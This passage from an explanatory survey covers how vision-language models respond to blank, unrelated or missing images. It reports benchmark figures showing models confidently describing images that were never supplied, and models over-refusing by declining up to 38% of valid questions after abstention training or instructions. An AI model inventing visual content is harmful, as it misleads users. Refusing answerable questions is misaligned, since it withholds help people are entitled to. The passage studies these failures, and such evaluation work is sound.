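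Their experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this account. Before further training, the model answered 44.7% of questions about blank or unrelated images as if the image were valid. Training it further on valid pictures alone raised this to 96.4%. When they added blank images with instructions to decline, it declined all the blank images in the test but still answered 91.6% of questions about unrelated ones. Adding unrelated images too brought the overall rate down to 6.1%, but the model then also declined 22.2% of valid questions. As with ordinary classifiers, learning to reject one kind of bad input did little for other kinds. (The automatic judge in these experiments tended to overcount failures.)

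In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the best-known closed models about images that were never supplied. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A missing image may be harder to notice than a noisy one. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B refused none of 1,300 questions without an image, although it had refused nearly every question about Hong and Quan's black images. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

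### When the question assumes an answer

A question such as "Which animal is this?" can bring back the forced choice, because it assumes that the picture shows an animal, and a model that accepts the assumption can only choose among animals. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) therefore treats judging whether an object is present separately from noticing that a question assumes an absent one. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), even Qwen3-VL models were less accurate on questions with a false premise (58%) than on those without one (74% to 81%).

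To tell the effect of the question from a failure of vision, researchers can keep the picture fixed and change only the words. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders did this with their flat-colour patches and three models that write answers. The models had to pick human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The table shows how often they answered "human":

| Model | Category names only | Categories described as kinds of face | Also told of a possible face-like pattern |
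|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patches were the same in every column, so the wording of the question accounts for all of the change. But even when the researchers only asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the patches, without suggesting that they showed people, it described a person every time. One answer was "a person standing in a room with a white wall".

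Instructions about declining also make a large difference to how often models refuse. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, paired ordinary pictures with questions that can't be answered from them. InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of the questions without any instruction. Telling it to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence raised this to 65.5% when the instruction came before the question and 57.4% when it came after. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the instruction worked better after the question. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests had little effect on either model, so the word "refuse" alone doesn't explain the increase.

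Instructions can also lead models to give more unsupported answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its rate of unsupported answers about blank and unrelated images from 44.7% to 89.9%. An instruction to abstain when appropriate lowered the rate to 7.0%, but the model then declined 38.0% of valid questions. Asadi and colleagues report that instructions common in model testing raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%.

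Offering "unknown" as an answer doesn't reliably help. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of images heavily degraded with noise but never when the image was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it in either case.

A refusal doesn't prove that a model has recognised that a picture is meaningless. *VisionTrap* (2025) showed PaliGemma surreal images with unanswerable questions, and the model most often replied that it had no training for such questions. One remedy, used in *Dr. No* (2026), is to pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one and give credit only if the model handles both correctly.

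The tests with noise and blank images used open-weight models, of which Qwen3-VL did best. The tests of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and the two Claude models covered only missing images. All four models date from 2025, so their rates may not apply to newer versions. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with abstract paintings, where a good answer would describe the lines and colours without claiming that they depict a spider web.
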